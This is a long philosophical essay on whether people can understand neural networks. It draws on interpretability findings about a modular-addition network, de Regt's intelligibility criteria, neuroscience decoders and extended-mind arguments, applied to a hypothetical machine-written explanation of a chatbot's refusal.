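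Later work cast doubt on the distinction between the two methods. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined networks of both kinds in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of Clock. In both kinds, the neurons received the sum of the two points, as in Pizza. They concluded that the Clock method "does not occur naturally in practice". The circles and the adding up of scores have held up better. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They found that each neuron works with a single frequency and gives a noisy signal, and that the neurons cancel out one another's errors.

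### Questions that a memorised description leaves open

Suppose Leo and Mira have both learned the description of the five circles and of how the network adds up the scores. Leo has memorised it as a text, while Mira has grasped it. Both can state how the network arrives at 13.

Suppose someone asks what would happen if the circle with frequency 35 were missing. Mira can work out that the lead of 13 over 21 would shrink from 3.6 to 1.6, because this circle contributes more to the lead than any other. If the circle with frequency 14 were missing instead, the lead would hardly change. Leo has memorized no sentence that answers this. Nanda and colleagues tested the network by removing frequencies in this way. Its error rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, but not when they removed any other. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell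 by 70%.

Mira can answer a different kind of question about Pizza networks, namely which inputs are most likely to cause errors. On an ordinary clock face, the centre is midway between 1 and 7 and also midway between 2 and 8, though the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. A network that relied on midpoints and had only one circle should therefore fail on numbers that sit opposite each other. One Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied counts to 58 and has a circle with frequency 17. Mira can calculate that numbers 26 or 33 apart sit almost exactly opposite each other on that circle, so these pairs are most at risk. When Zhong and colleagues cut the network down to a single circle, its overall accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs. With three circles, overall accuracy was 91.4%, because pairs that sit opposite each other on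 one circle usually do not on another.

She can also draw conclusions about networks that nobody has trained. A network that had to handle ten times as many numbers would not need ten times as many circles, since each new circle lowers the scores of most of the remaining wrong answers. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a bound for circles with randomly chosen frequencies. By their formula, six circles for 113 numbers, or eight for 1,130, are enough to give a 90% chance that the right answer leads every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. In their experiments on several kinds of network, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the size of the problem.

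Leo could also memorise the results of the removals. But the network has 56 possible frequencies, which could be removed in about 72 quadrillion combinations. Kelp's all-knowing being would have the whole list, but Leo could not learn it, and Mira does not need it. Yip and colleagues make a similar point about a table that lists the neurons' outputs for every possible input. They call it a "null interpretation" that provides no understanding of how the neurons work.

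Until someone asked about frequency 35, Mira had never considered it. She had the same description as Leo, but she could work out the answer from it. A defender of the received view can say that she knew more than Leo because she already knew implicitly what followed from the description. But then "knowing" would include the ability that grasping an explanation was supposed to add.

Mira may understand how the finished network adds without understanding why training produced a network that adds this way. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay (a pressure towards small weights during training) or something similar. Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained this as a competition between memorising the training pairs and using a general method, which can perform equally well with smaller weights. Memorising fewer pairs takes smaller weights, so a network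 that has learned the general method should lose it if training continues on far fewer examples. Varma and colleagues tested and confirmed this prediction, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

She should also be careful about other networks that add. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research on how Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger language model, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model uses the same base-10 method as for ordinary sums, rather than the circle of twelve months one might expect.

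A reader who grasped the 2023 account before it was corrected would have correctly predicted what happens if one of the five frequencies is missing. But she would have expected the distance between the two inputs on a circle to make no difference to how strongly the neurons respond. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the neurons respond most strongly when the inputs are close together, even in the supposed Clock network. Like the man with the refrigerator, she could not have told by reflection which of her answers were wrong.

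### Reciting an account and predicting nothing from it

The reply about thinner explanations does not help with Carla. The boy had heard only a small part of why his house burned down, but Carla has all of F, which leaves out nothing that matters. If knowing an explanation requires only having its full text and good reason to think it is true, then Carla knows better than anyone why the network refused. Yet she can't predict any better than Ana whether it would refuse a reworded request.

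More plausibly, Carla believes that the lines are true without believing what they state. Someone who speaks no Finnish can learn to pronounce a Finnish sentence, and a Finnish friend can assure her that it is true. If the sentence means that it will snow tomorrow, that does not make her believe that it will snow. Khalifa can therefore deny that Carla understands the refusal, because he thinks that understanding requires believing that one thing explains another, and that nobody could believe this without being able to answer what-if questions.

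Carla resembles the person repeating Finnish only if she can make nothing of any line. Suppose instead that the lines use familiar notions, and one describes a neuron that responds to the word "bleach". Carla can then say that the neuron would not have responded if the user had left out the word. But whether the network would still have refused may depend on thousands of other lines, and she cannot follow how they work together. She is like the mathematics student who accepts each step without seeing why the theorem holds. Grimm guesses that how much of a causal map a person needs depends on the occasion, so 40% might be enough at a cocktail party but not in an exam. On either occasion, Carla could recite all of F and still be unable to say what would have changed the network's answer.

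She could perhaps follow the lines as instructions, working through the reworded request with pencil and paper, and given enough time she would get the right answer. But she could do the same with the weights, and few people would say that doing the network's arithmetic made her grasp why it refused. Grimm requires that she be able to anticipate how a change in one thing would affect another, and someone who has to carry out the whole calculation to find out has not anticipated the effect. It is less clear whether having a program that answered such questions at once would help her.

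Khalifa and Grimm can thus agree that Carla does not understand the refusal. Khalifa would say that she lacks a belief, and Grimm that she lacks a grasp. These are the same reason if Grimm's footnote is right that nobody really believes one thing happened because of another without being able to say what would have happened otherwise.

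## De Regt's requirement that theories be intelligible to their users

Suppose Carla, who can recite all of file F but predict nothing from it, is given a program that immediately answers any what-if question about the refusal. She asks what would have happened if the user had not mentioned bleach, and learns that the network would have answered the request. In 2005 the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks discussed a more general device, an "oracle", which is a black box whose predictions always come true. They argued that an oracle would not be a scientific theory, because scientists want to "grasp how the predictions are generated" and to develop a feeling for what a theory implies in a concrete situation, as Chirimuuta recounts in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020).

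Anyone who can run a neural network has an oracle for it, because she can type in any request and see what comes out. Ana could do this before F existed, and she did not know why the network refused. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding*, the physicist David Deutsch adds that people with an oracle for every possible experiment would still need to know which experiments to ask about. Carla asked about bleach because she already suspected that it mattered. If she tried enough rewordings, she might notice that the network refuses whenever a request names two chemicals and mentions combining them. She would have found this pattern herself from the oracle's answers, and she could then often tell without running the network whether it would refuse. De Regt's account of understanding is about this ability.

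### The two criteria

De Regt gave the account its fullest form in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), which Khalifa reviewed for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The first criterion concerns phenomena. Scientists understand a phenomenon exactly when it has an explanation that meets two conditions:

- It is based on an intelligible theory.
- It has two basic values, empirical adequacy and internal consistency.

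An explanation is empirically adequate if it fits what scientists observe, and internally consistent if it does not contradict itself. De Regt calls both properties values because scientists may rank and apply them differently from case to case, though every scientific explanation must have both to some degree. In the earlier version of De Regt's account, as Kelp gives it, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an intelligible theory of it. The later version also requires an explanation based on the theory.

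Intelligibility, for de Regt, is the value that scientists attach to those qualities of a theory that help them use it. Using a theory means exercising the skill and judgment needed to construct explanatory models with it. The helpful qualities might include simplicity, familiarity or the ease with which people can picture what the theory describes. His second criterion gives a test:

- A theory T is intelligible for scientists in a context C if, without performing exact calculations, they can recognise the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T.

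De Regt counts a theory as intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. The physicist Werner Heisenberg introduced this idea, and Feynman endorsed it. The context includes the scientists' abilities and background knowledge, so a theory may be intelligible to one community but not another. De Regt does not claim that the condition is necessary, so scientists who cannot foresee a theory's consequences in this way might still find it intelligible, although he offers no other test.

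### Heating a gas

De Regt and Dieks illustrate the test with the kinetic theory of gases, on which a gas consists of molecules in rapid motion and its pressure comes from molecules hitting the container walls. Heating a gas in a sealed flask makes its molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Compressing a gas with a piston at constant temperature gives the molecules less distance to travel between walls, so they hit the walls more often, and the pressure also rises. Someone who reasons this way has found two characteristic consequences of the theory without calculating anything.

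A calculation gives the amounts. Mendoza (1961), in *A sketch for a history of the kinetic theory of gases*, notes that it is very simple and needs only the assumption that the impacts produce the pressure. In a box with sides of length l, a molecule of mass m that flies back and forth at speed v hits a given wall once every 2l/v seconds. Each impact reverses its motion and so delivers a momentum of 2mv, which makes an average force of mv²/l. In a real gas the molecules move in all directions, and on average only a third of v² belongs to motion towards and away from any one pair of walls. For N molecules in a volume V, the pressure p therefore satisfies

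pV = ⅓Nmv²,

where v² is now the average of the squared speeds. This average is proportional to the absolute temperature. Heating the flask from 27°C to 57°C takes the gas from 300 to 330 degrees above absolute zero, so the pressure rises by a tenth.

Someone who has followed the qualitative reasoning can see why the speed appears squared. The molecules move about 5% faster, so they hit about 5% harder and about 5% more often, which raises the pressure by about 10%. If she calculates that heating lowers the pressure, she will know she has made a mistake. A machine could instead track each of the roughly 25 billion trillion molecules in a litre of air and report the pressure. It might be more accurate, because the simple model ignores the size of the molecules and the forces between them. But a person who saw only its reports would not know why the pressure rose. When Mira worked out that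 Pizza networks tend to go wrong on numbers opposite each other on a circle, she was reasoning about a network as the physicist reasons about the gas.

### Why explaining might require intelligible theories

De Regt's case for the first criterion starts from the fact that somebody has to construct an explanation. It can be set out as follows:

1. To explain a phenomenon, scientists must construct a model of it and make deductions that connect the model with a theory.
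2. Constructing models and deductions takes skill.
3. Scientists can exercise this skill only with a theory that suits the skills they have, that is, with an intelligible theory.
4. So scientists cannot explain a phenomenon, and therefore cannot understand it, without a theory that is intelligible to them.

The gas example makes the second premise plausible. The kinetic theory does not require a physicist to treat molecules as points that never attract one another. She has to judge that this approximation is good enough for air in a flask but not for a gas about to liquefy. De Regt supports the third premise with cases from nearly three centuries of physics. For example, being able to picture a process helped some physicists but was of no use to others.

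However, the machine that produced F constructed the model and every deduction, and a second program checked them, so no person exercised any skill. If the machine has no skill in de Regt's sense, the second premise is false, because F is an explanation constructed without such skill. If the machine does have such skill, F does not refute the second premise, but the theory then has to suit the machine, and it does not follow that the theory must be intelligible to people.

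De Regt could avoid this dilemma by making the premise about understanding instead of explaining. *Scientific understanding* (2015) proposes that understanding a phenomenon means being able to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The machine cannot give Ana that ability by sending her a file. This version of the argument is harder to attack, but it assumes most of what de Regt set out to prove, so it needs support from examples such as Leo, who memorised the description of the five circles but could not say what would happen without one of them. Kelp's all-knowing being, who understands everything without any such skill, is an example against it, but no reader of F could know everything F implies.

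Even if the argument succeeds, the first criterion does not clearly exclude the checked unreadable account, because it requires an explanation to be based on an intelligible theory but does not require anyone to be able to read the explanation. Engineers have an intelligible theory of how networks calculate. They can see without arithmetic, for instance, that increasing the weight on a positive input will increase a neuron's sum. If the machine worked out F from this theory, then F is based on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is consistent. Read literally, the criterion then implies that scientists understand the refusal, although none of them can say why the network refused.

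De Regt surely did not intend this. Khalifa objects in his review that de Regt never explains what "based on" means, except that an explanation need not be derived from a theory to be based on it. One repair would be to require that the scientists who understand the phenomenon can use the theory to reach the explanation, or at least to follow it. Chirimuuta, for her own purposes, asks instead whether the model itself is intelligible, because neuroscientists draw no firm line between theories and models. By that standard F would have to be intelligible, and it is not.

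The criterion may also demand too much. Kelp argues that someone who follows Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies understands why the rate of fall does not depend on weight, but has at most a constraint on theories of falling, not a theory. Similarly, the researchers who explained why a paper label made CLIP misidentify an apple had no general theory of neural networks. De Regt might reply that sciences such as psychology and sociology also rely on "loosely circumscribed theoretical principles". But Khalifa notes that de Regt rejects intelligent design because nobody can use its principles to construct specific explanations that fit the facts. It is unclear how loose principles can be before they fail that test. The finding about CLIP's neurons seems to pass, since it led to a specific prediction about pictures and written names.

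### Objections from Trout and Khalifa

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that understanding is irrelevant to the quality of an explanation, and perhaps dangerous, because a sense of having understood can come from overconfidence or hindsight. He thought explanations should be judged by objective standards such as accuracy. By those standards, F is about as good as an explanation can be, and it does not matter that nobody can read it.

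De Regt replied in *Discussion note* (2004) by defending a pragmatic conception of understanding, which concerns what people can do with an explanation. This part of the reply succeeds, because a physicist who feels sure that she understands gases but has no idea what heating the flask will do fails de Regt's test. In *The Epistemic Value of Understanding* (2009), he argued that science cannot achieve its epistemic aims without these pragmatic aspects of explanation. That may be true as long as people do the explaining, but if one aim of science is to find correct explanations, the machine that produced F has achieved it without making anything intelligible to anyone. Trout could grant that people need intelligible theories, much as they need notes to remember a long calculation, and deny that we can learn anything about good explanations from that need.

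Khalifa raised a related objection in *Inaugurating Understanding or Repackaging Explanation?* (2012), arguing that earlier ideas about explanation can replace de Regt's account without loss. For example, if explaining something by deducing it from laws takes skill in making deductions, he asks whether anyone needs a theory of understanding to learn that. In his 2017 book he adds that the ability to picture a process or reason about it qualitatively is only a means of testing hypotheses.

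De Regt and Höhl answer Khalifa with his own example, particle scattering. Feynman's model gave Bjorken's purely mathematical laws a mechanical interpretation, so physicists could reason about scattering with pictures. They argue that treating this as only a means does little justice to physicists such as Emmanuel Paschos, who complained that nobody seemed to understand what the scaling meant. But the episode cannot settle the matter, because Feynman's model was both fuller than Bjorken's laws and easier to reason with.

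In File F, the explanation is complete and a reliable checker has verified it, but people cannot reason with it. If intelligibility were only a means to finding and testing explanations, people would lose nothing by lacking it once a machine had found and tested one. Yet Ana and Carla know hardly more about the refusal than before. Khalifa can account for this, since he holds that understanding requires a belief about what explains what, and they have none. But he then has to allow that intelligibility also lets a person take in the result of the tests.

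In *Should Friends and Frenemies of Understanding be Friends?* (2023), Khalifa proposes to unify the two accounts. He now thinks de Regt's account substantially improves on his own in describing how scientists consider possible explanations, while his own better describes how they compare them. This is a real concession, but it still ties intelligibility to the search for explanations, which a machine could also carry out.

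Khalifa's review also raises the worry that a story invented to fit the facts could be intelligible, empirically adequate and consistent, but wrong. The formula that matched the toy network's outputs but not its calculation is an example, since anyone with a little algebra can use it. De Regt accepts that intelligibility, not truth, is the crucial condition for understanding. Neuroscientists have had to consider how much accuracy they would give up for an intelligible model.

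### Models of the brain that predict better and explain less

Chirimuuta's first case concerns devices that let people move a cursor or a robotic arm using activity in the motor cortex, a part of the brain involved in movement. Electrodes record the neurons, and a program called a decoder converts the recordings into movements. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published a decoder that assumes each neuron fires most when the person intends to move in one preferred direction. It adds up the preferred directions, weighting each by how strongly its neuron fires. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires three times as strongly as one that prefers "left", the decoder predicts a movement about 18 degrees to the left of straight down. Anyone can see that if the "left" neuron fired more, the predicted movement would turn further left.

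This decoder falsely assumes that a typical neuron's firing follows the cosine of the angle between the intended direction and the neuron's preferred one, and that all preferred directions are equally common among the neurons. Researchers still used it for nearly three decades, and a 2010 review by Koyama and colleagues reported that the second error is compensated for when a person controls a device in real time. In 2006, Wu and colleagues introduced a decoder that still assumed a linear relation between firing and movement but smoothed out noise using an expectation of where the movement was heading.

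In 2012 David Sussillo and colleagues trained a neural network to do the same job without assuming anything about what the neurons represent. Monkeys using it reached their targets faster than with a decoder of the 2006 type. In 2016 it also beat the best decoder of that type on speed, accuracy and robustness to daily changes in the neurons' responses. But its builders could not say, even roughly, how a neuron's firing was related to the speed of the intended movement. When Chirimuuta wrote, patient trials used decoders of the 2006 type, and the networks had not yet been shown to work well in everyday tasks, partly because they needed so much computing power.

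The second case is vision. Early models supposed that a cell in the retina, or a "simple cell" in the first visual area of the cortex, adds up the light falling on one part of its field of view and subtracts the light falling on another. These models predict responses to dots and bars of light fairly well but fail on photographs and films. Models published in 1992 and 2008 added the influence of neighbouring cells but also did poorly on natural scenes. In 2016 McIntosh and colleagues trained networks on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of moving images. Even a network trained only on responses to random flicker predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well. In 2019 Cadena and colleagues found that networks also outperformed the best earlier models of cells in the cortex. Chirimuuta gives no percentages for these gains, so her comparison shows which models predict better but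 not by how much.

She argues that the older models were intelligible for four reasons:

- Researchers could draw a circuit of neurons that would behave as the model describes.
- The models stated assumptions about what the neurons were doing.
- They were mostly linear, so a larger input led to a proportionately larger output.
- Researchers knew the function that the model computed.

The networks lack all four. Chirimuuta writes that a Hempelian would have to say the networks had solved the problem of understanding these brain areas, since they show what response to expect. She replies that they do not show why the neurons compute this function and not some other. She infers that the networks are unintelligible partly because they fail de Regt's test, but de Regt says only that a theory is intelligible if it passes, so failing the test does not make a theory unintelligible. Her four reasons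 support the inference, because they explain why researchers cannot use the networks in other ways either.

Chirimuuta expects this trade-off to last. She notes that researchers who take trained networks apart may well find interpretable hypotheses in them. But she argues that the whole function a network computes, if written out, would be non-linear and have very many terms, so a neuroscientist could not tell from it how changing one variable would affect the response. This imagined equation is much like file F, because it makes explicit what the trained network contains only implicitly, and people still could not reason with it.

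Her argument is convincing about the long equation, but a long equation may have a short equivalent, and nobody can tell from its length whether it does. The network that adds on a circle would also look unintelligible if described by listing every neuron's output, yet a few sentences about five circles let Mira predict a great deal. But that network was trained on a simple task, and the responses of visual neurons to a forest may have no comparably short description.

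Chirimuuta compares degrees of intelligibility. Even if the networks always remain harder to reason with than the models of the 1980s, researchers might still learn to reason with them well enough. The older models do little to help anyone understand responses to natural scenes, because de Regt requires empirical adequacy as well as intelligibility, and these models have little empirical adequacy on natural scenes. Chirimuuta concludes that understanding does not require true or nearly true explanations, because intelligible models simplify and distort. Her cases support this for responses to dots and bars, which the simple models predict. For natural scenes, neither kind of model by itself gave researchers what de Regt's first criterion requires.

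### Skills change

Because intelligibility depends on skills and background knowledge, the same theory can be unintelligible at one time and intelligible at another. Newton's law of gravitation is one of de Regt's historical cases. In 1690 Christiaan Huygens thought it absurd that every piece of matter should attract every other across empty space. A century later, physicists were so used to forces of this kind that they took gravity as a model for electricity and magnetism. The example needs some care, because Huygens could follow Newton's reasoning and accepted that the pull on the planets weakens with the square of the distance. He found the theory hard to believe, which is different from being unable to work with it.

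The skill needed to understand the adding network is easier to identify. It is trigonometry, because the score on each of the network's circles is a cosine. A reader who has never learned trigonometry would find the description of the five circles useless, but after a few months of lessons she might be able to answer Mira's questions. Skills can also be lost. When Feynman prepared a lecture on planetary orbits in 1964, he could not follow part of Newton's geometrical proof, because it relied on facts about ellipses and related curves that physicists no longer learned. He devised another proof, although Newton's was still correct and many people had checked it.

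"No person could read F" can therefore mean that nobody has the skills now or that nobody could ever acquire them. If it means the first, de Regt's verdict that people do not understand the refusal holds only for the present, and they might come to understand it without any change to F. Chirimuuta accepts that the same network could become more intelligible to scientists with different mathematical methods, concepts and experience. How much training could help would depend on whether F is too long or uses concepts that nobody has. In the meantime, the certificate would be just as reliable, and its holders would still have to ask the oracle.

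## Whether the one who understands may be a machine

Ana and Carla do not understand why the chatbot refused the request about cleaning products, but the machine that wrote file F might. Call this machine M. It stores the whole file and uses it to answer any what-if question about the refusal correctly. Someone could still insist that nobody understands the refusal, because understanding requires a human mind. This could mean that an account of a network gives understanding only if

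- some mind, human or not, takes it in;
- a person could in principle take it in; or
- some living person does take it in.

The claim that understanding requires some mind is the easiest to accept. A file containing a correct explanation understands nothing, and even Khalifa's undemanding definition requires someone to believe the explanation. This claim excludes M only if M has no mind.

The claim about living people is false of understanding in general. If astronomers on a distant planet worked out why a star exploded, they understood the explosion, even if they died out before there were any people. The claim is more plausible as an account of what people mean by "we understand this network".

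What a person could understand in principle depends on which human limits we set aside. With unlimited time and a perfect memory, she could take in a file that was merely too long to read in an ordinary lifetime. But it is hard to see why her limits should affect what M understands. M would not understand the refusal any better if F took her 10,000 years to read instead of a million. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) cites the philosopher Angela Potochnik for the view that science aims at understanding for limited human minds. She may be right about what science is for, but people's aims do not determine what a machine can understand.

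### One exam for people and machines

*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposes to judge machines' understanding the way a physics teacher judges whether her students understand springs, by setting an exam rather than inspecting their brains. The proposal adapts a test by De Regt, a co-author, of whether scientists can foresee a theory's consequences. The exam covers three abilities, which the table illustrates with simplified versions of the paper's questions and with similar ones about the refusal.

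| Ability | Question about nature | Question about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Having the relevant information | What is the charge of the electron? | Which chemicals did the request name? |
| Constructing an explanation | Why do both hedgehogs and bears hibernate? | Why did the network refuse both this request and one about home-made fireworks? |
| Working out how things would have differed | How would a weight on a spring bounce if the spring were stiffer? | Would the network have refused if the user had asked about bleach and water? |

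A student who knows the formula for the spring can say that making it four times as stiff halves the time each bounce takes. Barman and colleagues would also ask her what happens if the spring breaks. The formula does not cover this, so she has to know when it stops applying.

Experts in each field would write the questions and keep the answers off the internet, and harder questions could count for more. The score measures a degree of understanding. Barman and colleagues admit it may be hard to agree on a pass mark, and that nobody yet knows the answers to some questions. They suggest asking machines some of those questions too, since a machine that answered correctly might understand something no person does.

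Krenn and colleagues had already proposed a different test in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). A teacher, who may be a machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions each of them separately. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. Barman and colleagues object that a teacher who understands could fail because the student learns badly, and that a teacher who understands nothing could pass because both give equally bad explanations. They would instead examine the student before and after the lessons, with new questions the second time, and examine the teacher separately.

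M would get full marks on its own exam about the refusal, but if no human can take in F, Ana's marks would hardly change after a term of lessons from M. These results correspond to two statements that are easy to confuse: "the network is understood", which is true if anyone or anything understands it, and "we understand the network", which is true only if we do.

### What language models understand

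M is imaginary, but there is evidence about real language models. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue that training a model to predict the next piece of text does not determine how it makes the prediction. They are answering sceptics who say that these models have only learned which words tend to follow which others. They assume that understanding consists in seeing connections, and they look for connections inside models.

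A model can connect words and pictures that refer to the same thing. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages, even when the text describes the bridge without naming it. The feature also influences what the model writes. When they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge. A model can also connect facts. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to the words "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely.

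The most demanding kind of connection is a principle that unifies many facts. The main example is the network that adds on a circle, which correctly computes sums that weren't in its training data. Beckmann and Queloz claim that it satisfies the main conditions philosophers have set for understanding why, including the inferential abilities that Grimm and Hills require. Their claim seems too generous. The network can only output one of 113 numbers, so on the exam it would get the sums right but couldn't answer any question that asks why, whereas Mira can explain how the network adds.

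Beckmann and Queloz are more cautious about large models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms working at the same time. Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating that the sum is about 92 and partly by working out that it ends in 5. Other researchers found a circuit in a language model that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but cruder mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible can override it. This makes the model less likely to accept a valid argument that includes an implausible statement, such as that apples are institutions. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that one cannot tell from a model's success whether it relies on a few principles or many shortcuts, so they would not trust it as they would trust a person who gave the same answers.

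### Whether M understands the refusal

This conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants to credit M with understanding because of its marks. Ned Block described a machine, now known as Blockhead, that seems intelligent but only looks up its replies in an enormous table. Few people would say that it understands anything. Barman and colleagues reply to critics of machine understanding that understanding might not depend on mechanisms like ours, and that we rarely inspect people's mechanisms before crediting them with understanding. They are right, but exams test people's understanding well partly because nobody can memorise enough answers to pass, whereas a machine can memorise far more.

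Even so, M cannot be a Blockhead, a machine that looks up every answer in a stored table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store an answer about each sequence, so if M answers every what-if question about rewording the request, it must work the answers out.

But it could do this by running a copy of the network. To find out what would have happened without the word "bleach", the machine could delete the word and run the copy. It could answer questions about changes inside the network in the same way, as Nanda and colleagues did by removing frequencies from theirs. Barman and colleagues say that anyone who can answer what-if questions should be able to answer why-questions too. The machine is a counterexample because, like the oracle that Ana had before F existed, it can test any proposed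 change but cannot say why the network refused.

Whether M does any better depends on how it handles questions that compare cases, such as why the network refused this request but answered one about bleach and water. M has F, which leaves out whatever makes no difference. If M can identify what two refusals have in common, and predict a third, without running the network on any of them, then it is doing what Mira did with the five circles, and it is hard to say what she has that M lacks.

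One candidate is belief, which Khalifa requires. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that whether information counts as a belief depends on the role it plays, not on where it is stored. They were writing about people, but their argument does not depend on brains. The contents of F guide what M says about the refusal much as Mira's beliefs guide what she says about addition. But most human beliefs also combine with desires to produce actions, and the contents of F do not, so M may at most believe things in a reduced sense.

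Consciousness is another possible requirement. Barman and colleagues consider it unsupported, and de Regt's kind of understanding does not depend on subjective awareness, as noted on the podcast Brain Inspired. A critic who insists on consciousness can deny that M understands anything, whatever its exam marks. But she must then accept that an exam can establish understanding in people only if we assume they are conscious.

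### Ana with M in her pocket

Now suppose that Ana, like Carla with her program, can get the answer to any what-if question about the refusal in seconds by using an app that sends her questions to M. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015), in *External representations and scientific understanding*, argue that people can gain new understanding of the world by manipulating models of it, and they treat modelling as extended cognition, thinking that happens partly outside the head. On this view, Ana might understand the refusal with M's help.

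Clark and Chalmers give the best-known argument for extended cognition. Players of the computer game Tetris have to fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the mind and about 0.3 seconds on the screen with a button. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens on a screen. They extend the argument to beliefs with the case of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address there. They say he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as a person with a normal memory would.

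They identify four features of Otto's relation to his notebook, and Ana's relation to M shares most of them:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant. Ana meets this condition if she makes a habit of asking M before she says or does anything about the refusal.
- The information is directly available to him without difficulty. The answers to Ana's what-if questions are, as long as she has her phone, but the explanation in F is not.
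- He automatically endorses what he finds. So does Ana, because she trusts M and the checker.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did. Ana has never considered most of M's answers, so she fails this condition.

Clark and Chalmers say that the condition about past endorsement is arguable, since people may acquire beliefs without ever considering them. If we drop the condition, Ana already believes countless things about what the network would have done. This has some plausibility, since we would say that most people believe there are no giraffes on the Moon, even though they have never considered the question.

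None of these beliefs has to be about why the network refused. When Otto opens his notebook, he can read the address. If Ana opened F, she would find lines she could not use, so the explanation is not available to her as the address is to him. M could send her a readable summary, and she would then understand something because of the summary, not because M is part of her mind.

The argument about processes does not help Ana either. Gertler, a philosopher who has criticised the extended mind, separates it from the argument about beliefs and illustrates it with a calculator that someone always carries and uses. M resembles the calculator more than the notebook, because it works out its answers. If surgeons put M inside Ana's skull, so that its answers came to her as hunches that were always right, she would feel sure that the network would have answered if the user had left out "bleach", but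 she would have no idea why. M would still give her no explanation, so if its location makes no difference, it gives her none on her phone.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart asks whether a network that predicts the weather can give scientists an understanding of why the weather behaves as it does. A scientist who has run the network many times may learn to anticipate its predictions. Beisbart grants her some understanding of the weather as a subject matter, but not of why a particular storm occurred, because she has no explanation to reason from. If she uses the network itself to answer what-if questions, he says that strictly speaking only the "coupled system" of person and computer understands, and that this system is "another subject".

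Toon, in *Where is the understanding?*, is more willing to locate understanding outside the head. Most people can't multiply 567 by 843 without pen and paper, and Toon argues that scientists often grasp how things are connected only by working with diagrams, equations and instruments. But someone who does the multiplication on paper follows every step and knows why she writes the second row one place to the left. Ana is like someone who sees only the answer, 477,981. Toon's argument would apply to her if M were a diagram she could work with.

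Barman and colleagues include "model-augmented humans" among those who could sit their exam. Ana would get nearly full marks with her phone and very few without it. The exam tests Ana either with her phone or without it, depending on what the examiners allow, so it cannot settle whether she understands.

### A machine that nobody understands

M is presumably a large neural network too, and nobody understands it. This suggests a regress:

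1. People can understand the chatbot only through M.
2. Nobody can come to understand something through a machine that she does not understand.
3. People could understand M only through another machine, which they would not understand either.
4. So people can never understand the chatbot.

The second premise is false, since children learn arithmetic from teachers whose brains nobody can explain. The regress also doesn't refute the claim that the network is understood, because M can understand the chatbot even if nobody understands M. Nobody can say in detail how Mira's brain produces her answers about the five circles, and we don't take that as a reason to doubt that she understands them. Still, M does not reduce the number of networks that nobody understands, because it takes the chatbot's place among them.

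A better version of the objection concerns trust. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* argues that confirming the reliability of AI takes a check that does not depend entirely on the systems being checked, and that for now such a check needs humans who understand. M's case has such a check, because people have read the short program that verified F and understand why it would reject a false account. They can also test M's answers to what-if questions by running the chatbot, with or without changing its internals. So people can trust M's claims about the refusal without understanding M, as long as the checker is as good as we have supposed.

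The checker cannot show whether M understands what it says. Beckmann and Queloz would look for the answer inside M, which requires someone to explain at least part of M. In 2025 Merullo and colleagues removed from language models the weights that matter only for a few inputs. The models largely lost the ability to recite their training texts but mostly kept the ability to reason logically. A similar experiment on M might reveal whether its answers depend on memorised cases, although it would not identify the principles M uses instead. People who want to establish by inspection that the chatbot is understood would therefore have to understand a little about M. They could give M an exam without understanding anything about it, but the result would be weaker evidence.

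### Who "we" are

If M understands the refusal, then the network is understood, at least in that respect. Khalifa could accept that M understands it if M has the beliefs he requires, and Grimm could accept it if M can anticipate the effects of changes without running the network. De Regt's account, as Barman and colleagues apply it to machines, would require the theory behind F to be intelligible to M. None of them would conclude that Ana understands the refusal. The idea of the extended mind comes closer to that conclusion, but Beisbart would credit the understanding to Ana and M together. Ana on her own would know what the network does but not why.

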